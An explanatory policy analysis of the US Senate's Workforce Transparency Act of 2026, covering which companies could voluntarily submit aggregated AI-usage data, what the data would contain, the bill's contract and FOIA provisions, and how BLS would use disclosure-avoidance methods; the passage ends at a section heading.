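# The Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, the Warner–Budd bill on AI use and jobs data

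## What the bill proposes, who is behind it and where it stands

The Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 is a US Senate bill that would create a way for companies to voluntarily give the federal government statistics on how people use artificial intelligence. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced it as S. 4476 on April 30, 2026. Companies that offer AI systems, and organizations that use those systems under a negotiated contract, could send aggregated figures to the Department of Labor. A company might report what share of conversations with its chatbot were for coding and what share were for translation, by state, by users' age range and over time. The department would pool participants' figures, publish them in an online database and send Congress a summary every year.

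The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lets companies report data on AI use but does not require them to. The official text uses the words "may submit", and a separate clause rules out reading the act as a duty to report. Federal agencies may not draw an adverse inference about a company that does not take part. The listed data cover the mix of activities people use AI for and how that mix varies by place, age and date. They do not include hiring, layoffs, employment or wages, although the bill's name may suggest that companies must disclose how many jobs they have cut because of AI.

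The bill is easy to misread because its sponsors and the press both describe it in terms of its hoped-for result. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*, for example, presented it as a push to collect data on AI's effect on the workforce. Warner and Budd want researchers to work out that effect, which companies would not report themselves.

One provision comes closer to counting workers. It would require the Labor Department to set up a working group on labor-market data that combine age with occupation, so that people can see how AI affects workers early in their careers. The group would only develop a process for publishing the data, which would describe the labor market in general rather than count jobs lost to AI.

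### Usage and outcomes, tasks and occupations

Usage data are statistics on what people do with AI systems. Outcome data are statistics on what happens to workers, such as employment, hiring, layoffs and wages. Warner and Budd propose to collect usage data in the hope of learning about outcomes, but a change in usage doesn't necessarily show how workers are faring. If the share of AI conversations about translation doubled in Ohio, translation agencies there might be laying people off, or nurses who never had a translator to call might be pasting in discharge notes, and the usage figure alone wouldn't show which.

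The other distinction is between a task and an occupation. A task is a piece of work, like drafting a contract or reconciling two spreadsheets, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. AI can take over a task without eliminating the occupation, and the number of people in that occupation may fall or rise. To link tasks to occupations, researchers often use O*NET, the Labor Department's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. They sort AI conversations by task, then look up which occupations involve each task.

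The bill does not require that method. The Labor Department would define its own task categories, and the examples in the U.S. Senate text are as broad as "writing" and "research". Almost every office job involves writing, so a rise in that category would not identify a particular occupation.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department's statistical agency, would run the program. It already produces much of the country's data on employment outcomes, including the monthly unemployment rate and payroll figures. It would have to coordinate with the Census Bureau, the Commerce Department agency that conducts the household interviews used to calculate the unemployment rate.

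### The sponsors' reasons, and a dispute about job losses

The bill opens with six findings, statements of fact that Congress would adopt by passing it. The most important is that AI's most immediate effects on the labor market are happening at the "task, skill, and workflow level", and that AI is not yet eliminating whole occupations. This finding makes it reasonable for the rest of the bill to focus on statistics about tasks, which would matter less than statistics about job losses if AI mostly removed jobs rather than rearranging tasks.

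The remaining findings are that AI is already widely used, that it raises productivity by speeding up routine mental work, and that it may create new kinds of jobs. Another is that policymakers, workers, educators and employers lack timely, standardized information about AI's use and effects, and that aggregated figures could supply some of it without exposing trade secrets or individuals. The last is that a federal framework would reduce fragmentation across the states and put AI companies on an equal footing, although the bill has no clause overriding state law. The bill's stated purposes are to create a federal framework for sharing de-identified data, improve the evidence for policy, protect privacy and business secrets, and promote public trust.

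In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), Warner spoke of a "measurable effect on the U.S. workforce" that is bound to grow. Budd's statement, which also appears in the Office of Sen. Ted Budd's *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026), focuses instead on productivity, which he seems to assume AI is raising. Budd also called for "real-time data", which the bill would not deliver because companies could submit only information at least 91 days old.

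The sponsors' one-page summary also makes a much stronger claim than the bill itself. According to the summary, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), AI is mainly changing the nature of jobs "rather than directly eliminating jobs". The bill's finding is about the wholesale elimination of occupations. That finding could be true even if the summary is false, because an occupation can survive while half the people in it are out of work.

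The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill. In the statement that Warner's office published, the group's CEO, Brendan Steinhauser, said that more than 100,000 Americans had lost jobs in AI-driven layoffs and that he expected the number to rise. The statement gives no source or time period for the figure. It is also hard to be confident of such a number at present. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of earlier bills on AI and jobs by the AI policy research organization GovAI, leaves open whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI at all.

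Steinhauser and the bill's findings do not contradict each other, because a hundred thousand layoffs spread across many employers would not wipe out an occupation. But the two give quite different impressions, and the bill would not settle which is closer to the truth. Companies would not report layoffs under the bill, so their figures in its database could not confirm or refute Steinhauser's number.

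Witnesses at a Senate hearing on July 29, 2026, mostly agreed with the findings. Liya Palagashvili, who directs the Labor Policy Project at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told senators that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Palagashvili thinks the figures for young workers in the fields most exposed to AI look more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that part of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Ken Clark, who runs the Indianapolis workforce group EmployIndy, told the panel that AI was reshaping far more jobs than it was replacing. Clark's larger worry was that AI would disrupt the career paths through which workers gain experience and keep building skills.

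This is expert opinion from a hearing about how poor the existing data are, so it should not carry too much weight. But Palagashvili's point about hiring is important for judging the bill. When a firm quietly stops recruiting juniors, nobody is laid off, and the change would not show up in a count like Steinhauser's or in usage data.

### Who endorsed it

Warner's office lists nine supporters:

- Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and ChatGPT models
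- Google and Microsoft
- the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies
- SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit
- SCSP Action Program, the advocacy arm of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national security
- the Alliance for Secure AI
- Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who directs the university's Digital Economy Lab

Five of the nine supplied statements for the release. Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance expect the data to improve understanding of AI deployment, productivity gains and new jobs, and neither mentions job losses. Chan Park of OpenAI wrote of a "privacy-preserving picture of how AI is actually being used across the economy", which fairly describes what the bill would collect. SeedAI's Joshua New called the bill a step in the right direction, arguing that nobody has enough data to know how AI is changing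 work, let alone what to do about it. Steinhauser wanted lawmakers to go further than transparency.

The bill's listed supporters include four of the companies that hold the most data on AI use. The bill would invite these companies to share that data but not require them to. The list includes no labor unions and no companies that would take part mainly as customers of AI, although such customers could also submit data.

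### Warner's other proposals

S. 4476 is one of several bills from Warner on AI and work. In November 2025 Warner joined Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, on the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large employers report AI-related layoffs. The Investing in American Workers Act, which followed in December, would change the tax code to reward employers for training that leads to recognized credentials. In March 2026 Warner pressed the federal statistical agencies to collect more data on AI and work, and introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act with Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota.

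The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) would address the same lack of knowledge by creating a commission. The leaders of both parties in both chambers would appoint ten voting members, four of them sitting members of Congress and the rest outside experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would join without a vote. Within seven months of enactment, the commission would have to publish estimates of how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years, along with its level of confidence in them. Within 13 months, it would have to give Congress legislative recommendations on topics including retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and AI education.

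Those forecasts would be very hard to make well. The bill specifies the six-digit level of the North American Industry Classification System, which separates hundreds of industries, and the commission would have little more than half a year. But its co-chairs could subpoena witnesses and records, a power the Labor Department would lack under S. 4476.

The commission bill also drew a wider coalition. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists universities, a human-resources society, IBM, Workday and Meta among the bill's endorsers. Meta, which has its own AI assistant, is not on the later list of supporters for S. 4476. Anthropic and OpenAI are on that list but not on the earlier one.

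In July 2026 Warner included workforce disruption in a broader AI agenda. PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026) describes a package of six new bills, alongside planned and earlier ones, with four priorities: workforce disruption, infrastructure, competition and safety, and national security.

### Where it stands

The Senate referred S. 4476 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. Congress Docket's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists that referral as the latest action, the second of seven steps from introduction to signature. Most bills never get a committee vote. To become law, a bill normally has to pass in committee and then in the full Senate, where opponents can usually force a 60-vote threshold. The House must then pass the same text, and the president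 must sign it.

In July 2026, wtfvote.us' *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) also showed no action after the referral and no votes. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which draws on Congress.gov, listed a single cosponsor that summer, meaning that no other senator had joined Warner and Budd. It also listed no direct appropriations, so BLS would have to find the money for the program elsewhere. The bill had no House companion, a matching bill that supporters often introduce in the other chamber to speed passage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, both from California, introduced one for the commission bill in April, as Obernolte's office announced in *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026).

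S. 4476 also has a competitor in its own committee, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, chairs the subcommittee that held the July hearing, and John Hickenlooper of Colorado is its senior Democrat. Both used the hearing to promote their bill, Roll Call reported. The PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also encourage companies to share data voluntarily, which overlaps with the Warner–Budd bill. It includes funding, and the amounts in the American Action Forum tracker add up to $53.5 million over five fiscal years.

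A different bill advanced in the House, the AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement (AWARE) Act. Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Education and Workforce Committee, introduced it on June 22, and the committee approved it 19 to 14 three days later. According to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*, the bill directs BLS to gather data on AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, employment and wages. S. 4476 would not collect such outcome data from companies.

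The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. A bill still in committee in early December 2026 has about four weeks left, and its best chance is usually to be added to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. If S. 4476 lapses, Warner and Budd could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and have to be referred to committee again.

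## Who could submit data, and what the data would contain

Section 3 of the bill defines who may send data to the Labor Department, and section 4 lists what the data may cover. Section 5(a) forbids some submissions, in terms so broad that much of what the department receives would depend on companies' own contracts.

### Who qualifies

Both providers and enterprise customers could submit data. A provider is any person or company that "develops, deploys, or makes available" a covered AI system. An enterprise customer is a business, government body or institution that uses such a system under a negotiated contract on data use, confidentiality or disclosure. Either becomes a "participating entity" when it chooses to take part.

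Who could submit data, and what the data would contain, depends largely on what counts as a covered AI system. The bill takes its definition of AI from the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Congress passed that definition before ChatGPT existed, and it is broad enough to include spam filters. The bill narrows it to systems available to consumers or businesses. It also excludes systems that a company makes mainly for internal use, those that serve only academic or non-commercial research, and those built for "a narrow, discrete technical function without general-purpose capabilities".

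A public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude clearly qualifies, and its developer could submit data on it. Other companies probably could too, because the definition covers anyone who deploys the system or makes it available. That might include a cloud company that resells the model or a startup that has built a contract-drafting app on it. All of them could then report the same conversation, and the Labor Department would have to write a rule against double counting because the bill doesn't have one.

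A bank that trains a model for its own analysts could not submit data on it. The model is not a covered system, because the bank does not offer it to consumers or other businesses. (The separate exclusion for internal tools is oddly worded. It applies to systems "designed and marketed" for the maker's own use, and companies don't usually market software to themselves.) If the bank's assistant instead runs on an OpenAI model under a negotiated contract, the bank is an enterprise customer and could report on the same analysts doing the same work.

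A bank can also download a free model and run it on its own servers. Whether that bank could take part depends on the meaning of "deploys", which the bill does not define. The word probably means deploying a system for others to use, which would leave this bank out. If it also covered giving a model to one's own staff, any firm that buys ChatGPT for its employees would be a provider, and the bill would hardly need a separate category for enterprise customers.

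The bill probably excludes tools that only translate, as a narrow technical function, even though it lists "translation" as an example of a task category. The translation figures would then come from general chatbots and miss dedicated translation products. If a hospital switched from a dedicated translation service to a chatbot, the database would show an increase in AI translation even though the amount of machine translation hadn't changed.

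A firm that signs up online under a provider's standard terms is not an enterprise customer, because it has not negotiated anything. A customer accepts OpenAI's *Services Agreement* by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect on electronic consent or first access. Data on the AI use of a firm with standard terms could reach the department only as part of the provider's totals, unless the firm also offers its own AI product. A firm that negotiated the price but accepted the standard data terms is harder to classify, because it has a negotiated contract that governs data use but did not negotiate the data terms.

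A large company with a fully negotiated contract clearly qualifies to submit data, and it may well have the data. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace may be able to see logs and other information about how their staff use it. The company would still have to sort that activity into task categories, and the bill's definition of the data would also be a problem.

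### Statistics that identify no employer

Companies would submit what the bill calls "aggregated workforce transparency data", which is statistical information that combines many users, accounts, interactions or customers. The data must not identify a particular person, household or employer, or reasonably allow anyone to identify one. It also must not disclose model weights, training data, source code, system architecture or anything that a provider has defined by contract as confidential.

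A provider can meet these tests by pooling data from thousands of customers, but an enterprise customer can report only on itself. If a carmaker submitted figures on its own staff, the department would know which employer they described. The bill is clearly meant to include enterprise customers, so the sensible reading is that the figures must not identify the employer once its name is removed. Even then, a statistic for a small metropolitan area might point to the only large employer there. The department's regulations would have to define when figures count as identifying an employer.

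### The four listed categories

Section 4 lists the mix of tasks, how that mix varies by place and by age, and changes over time. A provider might report that 30% of interactions were for writing and 20% for coding, then give the same breakdown for Ohio or Greater Cleveland, for users aged 18 to 24, and for each quarter. The bill refers to adult age ranges, so the data would not cover minors. The bill does not call for breakdowns that combine place and age, so a company could supply everything on the list without showing what young adults in Ohio do with AI.

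These figures are shares, which can hide growth in total use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, generated for customers grew roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. If the mix of tasks had held steady over those months, a table of shares would have shown no change. The category for trends covers "changes in usage patterns", which could include growth in volume, but a company could also satisfy it by sending only changes in percentages.

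The bill does not define an interaction either. Chatterji and colleagues measure messages, active users and the amount of text generated, and these measures can give quite different impressions. When an AI agent spends three hours rewriting a program, one company might count a single interaction and another might count hundreds.

Companies would provide the age breakdown only where reasonably feasible and consistent with privacy safeguards or laws. Workplace accounts may not record users' ages. Chatterji and colleagues instead used job titles to sort employees by seniority, and found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior workers do. Seniority, which is not on the bill's list, might be more useful than age to anyone worried about entry-level jobs.

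### Who decides what counts as a task

The Secretary of Labor would set the task categories and update them from time to time. The bill requires the Secretary to do this through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the standard procedure for making binding federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. It then takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. After reviewing them, it may change the proposal before publishing the final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. The rule generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. If the rule counts as significant, a White House office also reviews it before publication.

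Anyone could comment, so AI companies could press for categories that match the ones they already use, and unions could ask for categories closer to actual occupations. The procedure is slow, and an agency has to repeat it to amend a rule, so a list written before a new kind of AI use appeared would stay in force until the department finished another round.

Section 6(c) also tells the Secretary to issue non-binding guidance within 180 days on several subjects, including definitions and classifications for the same task categories. The Congressional Research Service notes that guidance does not need public comment. Perhaps the drafters meant the rule to fix the list of categories and the guidance to explain how to sort conversations into them, but the text does not make that clear. A department in a hurry might be tempted to define the categories mostly through guidance.

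### What is missing

The list omits occupation and industry, as well as outcome data such as hiring and layoffs. Companies also would not have to distinguish between a person who asked AI to check a report and one who had it write the whole report.

The bill also doesn't separate work from personal use. *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*, a briefing from the Conference Board, a business research group, describes data on where workers use AI and how old those workers are. But the bill refers only to interactions, which could include a retiree asking for a soup recipe. One of its sample categories, "job-related assistance", doesn't clearly identify work use, because it could mean help with a job or help finding one. If it means help with a job, it overlaps with writing, coding and most of the other examples.

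Mixing work and personal use in the data could mislead people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing is a large part of work use. If writing made up 40% of work conversations and 20% of personal ones, and there were equal numbers of each, it would make up 30% of the total. If personal use then tripled while work use stayed the same, that share would fall to 25%. A reader might conclude that workers were using AI less for writing, even though their use had not changed.

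Separating work use from personal use is not especially hard. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used a language model to label each message as likely to be part of someone's work ("rewrite this HR complaint") or unlikely to be ("does ice reduce pimples?"). *How People Use ChatGPT* sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. On 194 conversations that people had labelled by hand, it reported agreement of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

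The type of product can also help show whether people are using AI for work. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that only a little over 2% of prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers, were for informal exchange or entertainment. The Labor Department could therefore roughly separate work from personal use by publishing data on workplace products separately from data on consumer chatbots. The bill does not require this, but it does not rule it out as long as nobody can trace the figures to a particular participant.

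### How far the list can stretch

Section 4 lets companies submit aggregated data "including (as reasonably feasible)" data on the four categories, and both "including" and "as reasonably feasible" affect how much they might send. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Intro to Drafting* (2026), a guide for bill writers, explains that in a definition "means" is exclusive and "includes" is not. A term that "includes" A, B and C must cover those and may also cover D. The guide is for the House, but the convention is general. On that reading, companies could also submit data outside the four categories. The sponsors seem to agree, since Sen. Mark Warner's office names three of the categories and adds "and more" in its *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026).

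So a provider could probably add seniority, industry or a split between work and personal use. It might also be able to submit employment figures. The definition of the data uses "means", but it covers "statistical information" that passes the tests on aggregation and confidentiality, and it doesn't mention AI use. A payroll-software company that offers its customers an AI assistant is arguably a provider, and it has headcounts for thousands of employers. Read literally, the bill would let it submit those headcounts in pooled form. The department might well refuse them, since one of the bill's stated purposes is data-sharing about the use of AI. A single employer would have a harder time submitting its own layoff figures, because they would be about an identifiable employer.

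The phrase "as reasonably feasible" lets a company that opts in leave out age or location if it finds them hard to establish. Without the phrase, the department could have insisted that every participant supply all four breakdowns. The bill does not specify who judges feasibility, and in a voluntary program the company's own view would probably prevail.

The Conference Board expects the department to settle the specific data points through rulemaking, which is plausible because submissions must comply with any regulations the Secretary issues. But the only item the bill expressly assigns to notice and comment is the list of task categories, and a regulation can't make a voluntary participant submit data it doesn't want to share.

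### The 91-day rule

A submission could contain only information that is at least 91 days old, and a company's first submission could go back two years. If a company first submitted on October 1, 2027, its data could cover the 21 months from October 1, 2025 to July 2, 2027.

After that, the bill sets no timetable, though Sen. Mark Warner's office expects companies to submit on a "regular cadence". If this company submitted quarterly, its next batch would arrive on January 1, 2028, and could include data up to October 2, 2027. Until that batch arrived, the department's newest figures from the company would end at July 2, making them six months old by New Year's Eve. If the company submitted annually, they could be almost 15 months old before the next batch arrived. The department would also need time to pool and publish the data it received.

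The AI figures would be older than the official employment figures they are supposed to help explain, because BLS normally publishes its monthly jobs numbers within a few weeks. They would therefore not be the "real-time data" that Sen. Ted Budd's office hoped for in its statement.

Still, the 91-day delay is not long compared with the delay in what companies release now. The August 13, 2026 version of the study by Chatterji and colleagues covers use only through March. The bill gives no reason for choosing 91 days, but a likely one is commercial, since rivals and investors can do less with figures that are a quarter old.

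The two-year look-back would give researchers a baseline from before the program began, but only if companies had sorted their old conversations by task or still had them to sort. The tool that OpenAI used to classify ChatGPT Enterprise messages for the study was available only from October 30, 2025. In the example above, OpenAI would therefore lose one month of data, but a company that started classifying later would lose more.

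### What companies may not submit

Section 5(a) lists what a participating entity "may not submit", the wording that the House Office of the Legislative Counsel prefers for a prohibition. The list includes information linked or reasonably linkable to an individual, trade secrets, algorithms, model weights, training datasets, source code, and "performance data" on a specific employer, customer or individual. The bill doesn't define "performance data", which might mean a worker's productivity, a customer's sales or how well the AI performed.

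The exclusion for contracts is much broader. A company could not submit anything that its agreements with consumers, users or customers prohibit it from disclosing. The exclusion also covers agreements that restrict how the company may use or aggregate data. Under section 5(c), the act would not override any such contract.

Existing contracts restrict how AI companies can use customer data. Anthropic treats everything business customers type in, and everything the model returns, as the customer's confidential information, which it may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement limits its use of customer content to providing the service, complying with the law, enforcing policies and preventing abuse.

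There is a reasonable argument that a statistic isn't confidential just because the conversations behind it are. A statement that 20% of customers' messages were about code reveals nobody's message. But a provider has to process the messages to calculate that figure, and filling a federal database is hard to describe as part of serving the customer. In practice, OpenAI has treated its contracts as allowing this kind of work. Chatterji and colleagues ran automated classifiers over messages from ChatGPT Enterprise, using de-identified data and reporting only aggregate results. A customer's lawyers might read the same contract more strictly.

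OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) is a further obstacle. When a customer lets OpenAI process Americans' personal data in de-identified form, OpenAI must contractually bind anyone it shares that data with to keep it de-identified, which it could not do for every visitor to a public database. The clause may not apply to broad percentages, since they are probably no longer personal data of any kind, but that argument is weaker for figures on small age groups in small cities.

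A provider could withhold almost everything by drafting its terms with this exclusion in mind. It would not need a customer's signature, because the exclusion also protects whatever a company "otherwise commits to protecting from disclosure" in its own policies or representations. One sentence in a privacy policy would be enough, and the bill contains no test of good faith. This matters more for a company that wants to send only some data than for one that wants to send none, which can decline to take part. A company could report on writing and coding, promise in a policy never to disclose figures on customer-service automation, and still call itself a participant.

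The exclusion might make it hard for companies to share data even if they want to. The standard terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI allow them to disclose confidential information when the law requires it. That exception could apply under a mandatory reporting law, but it would not apply under S. 4476, which would not require companies to submit data. A provider could change its standard terms to permit submissions, and Anthropic can do so on 30 days' notice. But those changes do not apply retroactively, so the old terms might still cover conversations from the two-year look-back. Changing negotiated contracts would take longer because the provider would have to ask each large customer.

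## How submissions would be protected, published and policed

A participating company would do most of the privacy work before sending the government anything. It would sort and count its users' interactions, remove anything that could identify someone, and send the resulting statistics to the Labor Department. The department's Bureau of Labor Statistics would then combine them with other companies' figures and publish the totals.

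### From the company to the database

Section 5(d) of the U.S. Senate text requires a participating entity to "apply aggregation, anonymization, and de-identification techniques" consistent with guidance from the Secretary of Labor. This means combining data from multiple users and removing names and other details that could identify someone. Section 5(b) also makes companies leave data out, or group it more coarsely, where another law requires it.

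Under this arrangement, the department would never hold anyone's conversations, so nobody could steal them from it. But BLS couldn't re-sort the conversations if it disliked a company's method, and some data would be lost unnecessarily. Suppose four providers each drop any figure based on fewer than 1,000 users, and each has 600 users in Boise who translate with AI. All four would drop their Boise figures, although BLS could have pooled the 2,400 users.

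The bill is unclear about whether participants must follow the guidance. Section 6(c) calls it "non-binding", yet under section 5(d) participants "shall" use techniques consistent with it. Section 6(d) requires binding regulations on how far participants must aggregate and anonymize their data, so the department could sensibly put its requirements there and keep the guidance for examples. The guidance would also cover reporting formats and ways to limit paperwork, including alignment with existing federal data collection, which might include the department's current data agreements with AI companies.

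The Secretary of Labor would be formally in charge, acting through the head of BLS. The bill does not specify what the Census Bureau would contribute.

The Secretary must ensure that neither the public database nor the annual report to Congress attributes data to a specific participating entity or an identifiable person. The bill makes no exception for consent, so BLS could not publish data identified as OpenAI's even if OpenAI asked it to, though OpenAI could publish the same numbers itself.

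### Deadlines and money

The bill requires the guidance and the regulations within 180 days of enactment. It sets no deadline for the database, the first report to Congress, or the separate working group on age and occupation. Sen. Mark Warner's office describes a process to collect the data and make them available within 180 days, and FedScoop reported the same deadline for assembling the data. Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary could issue the guidance and regulations on time and then take three years to build the database without missing a deadline.

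Notice-and-comment rulemaking could fit into 180 days, but the schedule would be tight. The usual 30-day comment period would leave about 150 days for drafting, revision and any White House review. The waiting period before a rule takes effect could fall after the deadline, because the Secretary only has to "issue" the regulations by then.

The rule would also be hard to write quickly. The department would have to decide when a statistic identifies an employer and how to avoid counting the same conversation twice, and companies would probably comment at length on both. A late rule seems more likely than a rushed one, and the bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The department might also postpone the list of task categories, which has no deadline of its own. The 180-day deadline applies to the list only if it is among the regulations "necessary to carry out this Act".

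The bill authorizes no money. Unless Congress added some in a spending bill, the rulemaking, the submission system and the checking of every table would draw on the same funds as BLS's existing statistics.

### Why two companies are not enough

Leaving companies' names out of a table does not necessarily hide their figures. Suppose two providers report a combined 100,000 coding interactions in Ohio, and BLS publishes only that total. If the provider that supplied 60,000 knows there was only one other contributor, it can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival supplied 40,000. The rival can do the same.

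Statisticians deal with this problem through disclosure avoidance, a set of methods that stop published statistics from revealing facts about one person or firm. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter in a handbook on the subject, gives the example of two mining companies that are the only ones in their region.

S. 4476 may not forbid BLS to publish the Ohio total, because a figure for "all providers" does not attribute 40,000 interactions to anyone. The rival infers that from the total. The department could adopt a stricter reading in its regulations, and BLS would almost certainly want one, because it already withholds employment figures that would expose an employer in this way.

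Even a total of 100,000 can reveal a company's figures if too few companies contributed to it. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a federal manual on disclosure avoidance, distinguishes counts of respondents from the amounts respondents report, which it calls magnitude data. In the Ohio table, the respondents are two companies, and the interactions are the amounts they report.

The simplest safeguard is to require a minimum number of contributors, usually three. Under that rule, BLS would withhold the Ohio total, which has only two contributors.

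Three contributors may still be too few. Suppose they supplied 60,000, 39,000 and 1,000 interactions. The second-largest provider subtracts its 39,000 and is left with 61,000, so it can estimate the largest provider's figure to within 2%. The p-percent rule, which SDCTools recommends, guards against this. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, an agency withholds the figure when

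T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the remainder supplied by the smaller companies, which is also the error in the second-largest company's estimate of the largest company's figure. The rule requires that error to be at least p percent of the largest company's figure. If p is 10, the Ohio figure fails because the remainder is 1,000 and the minimum is 6,000. A split of 54,000, 36,000 and 10,000 would pass because the remainder is 10,000 and the minimum is 5,400. With only two contributors, the remainder is zero, so the figure fails whatever value of p the agency picks.

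A cruder dominance rule withholds a figure only if one company supplies more than, say, 90% of it, so it would allow a figure with the 60,000, 39,000 and 1,000 split to be published. Adding many small enterprise customers wouldn't necessarily fix the problem either. If a hundred of them together supplied the last 1,000 interactions, the table would have 102 contributors and still fail the p-percent rule.

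The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) already applies rules of this kind to a count of jobs and wages that covers more than 95% of US jobs. According to its handbook, *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*, BLS withholds figures where necessary to protect employers' identities but still includes them in state and national totals. BLS keeps the details of its method secret because a company that knew the exact cutoff could guess a rival's number more accurately.

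InContext's *What Do You Mean the Data Are Suppressed?*, a guide for users of Indiana data, reports that BLS did not disclose mining employment in Martin County because a stone company was the only employer in the sector. The guide also describes an 80 percent rule, for which BLS combined all of a firm's establishments in an area. If BLS treated AI companies the same way, Google would count as one contributor even if it reported separately on several products.

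### What BLS would have to withhold

If only one or two companies took part, these rules would require BLS to withhold every figure, including the national ones. With three or more, what BLS could publish would depend on the companies' relative size and on what each chose to send. For example, if four companies reported nationally but only two of them reported by state, BLS might be able to publish the national mix of tasks but no state figures.

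Publishing percentages would not solve this. Suppose BLS averaged two providers' coding shares and published 25%. A provider whose own share was 30% would know that the other's was 20%. (The average would also be a poor statistic, since it would give a small provider the same weight as a huge one. To weight them properly BLS would need to know each company's total volume, which is not on the bill's list.)

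Withholding one figure often requires withholding others. If BLS published Ohio's total and every task category except coding, readers could find the coding figure by subtraction. BLS would have to hide at least one more category, a step called complementary suppression. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* gives an example using a made-up table with 16 cells, six of them sensitive. Hiding one set of nine cells protected all six. Another set of nine looked safe, but a reader could recover one of the sensitive numbers by adding and subtracting whole rows and columns.

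BLS could instead merge categories, such as Ohio with Indiana or coding with analysis. Or it could add noise by altering each company's figure by a small random amount before calculating the total. Suppose BLS raised the first provider's 60,000 by 8%, lowered the second's 40,000 by 7%, and published 102,000. The first provider would now estimate its rival's figure at 42,000, only 5% off. To keep either company from getting within 10% of the other's number, BLS would have to publish a total that was wrong by at least 6,000. Noise works much better with many contributors, because their errors partly cancel out. Yang, Pramanik and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation Of BLS Noise Research* that the Census Bureau has used noise for workforce statistics, and that BLS has studied it for its jobs count because of concerns about suppression.

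The bill's two-year look-back could also reveal a single participant's data. If the database showed 100,000 coding interactions in Ohio for late 2026, and BLS revised the total to 130,000 after a new participant submitted its first two years of data, anyone who had saved the old table could see that the newcomer had 30,000. BLS could prevent this by waiting until several newcomers had joined before revising old figures, but that would delay the historical data the look-back is supposed to provide.

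### The exemption from public records requests

Section 5(e) exempts the submitted data from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Under FOIA, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Without this exemption, a reporter or a competitor might use FOIA to obtain each company's submission, which would defeat the purpose of pooling them.

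The clause may have a technical flaw. Exemption 3, a paragraph of FOIA, lets agencies withhold information that other statutes protect from disclosure. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, a statute enacted after October 28, 2009 must specifically cite that paragraph to qualify. S. 4476 cites only the U.S. Code section that contains all of FOIA. In *Long v. ICE* (2015), a federal district court would not let the government rely on a 2014 law that lacked the citation.

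Two appeals courts later reached different results on a provision that protects gun-tracing data and also lacks the citation. The Second Circuit enforced the provision because its meaning was plain and the citation rule came from an earlier statute, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF* (2020). The Ninth Circuit ruled the other way the next year, but the Department's *Ctr. Investigative Reporting v. DOJ* (2021) notes that no party in that case had disputed that the citation rule applied.

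A court would probably uphold the exemption in S. 4476 because the clause has no other purpose, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "(b)(3)" to the citation.

The FOIA exemption covers "aggregated workforce transparency data", which by definition do not identify a person or an employer. If a company mistakenly sent a file that named a customer, the file would not meet this definition, so the exemption arguably wouldn't protect it, even though such a file would need protection most. The department would have to rely on FOIA's other exemptions, such as those for personal privacy and confidential business information.

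### Whether the federal statistics law would apply

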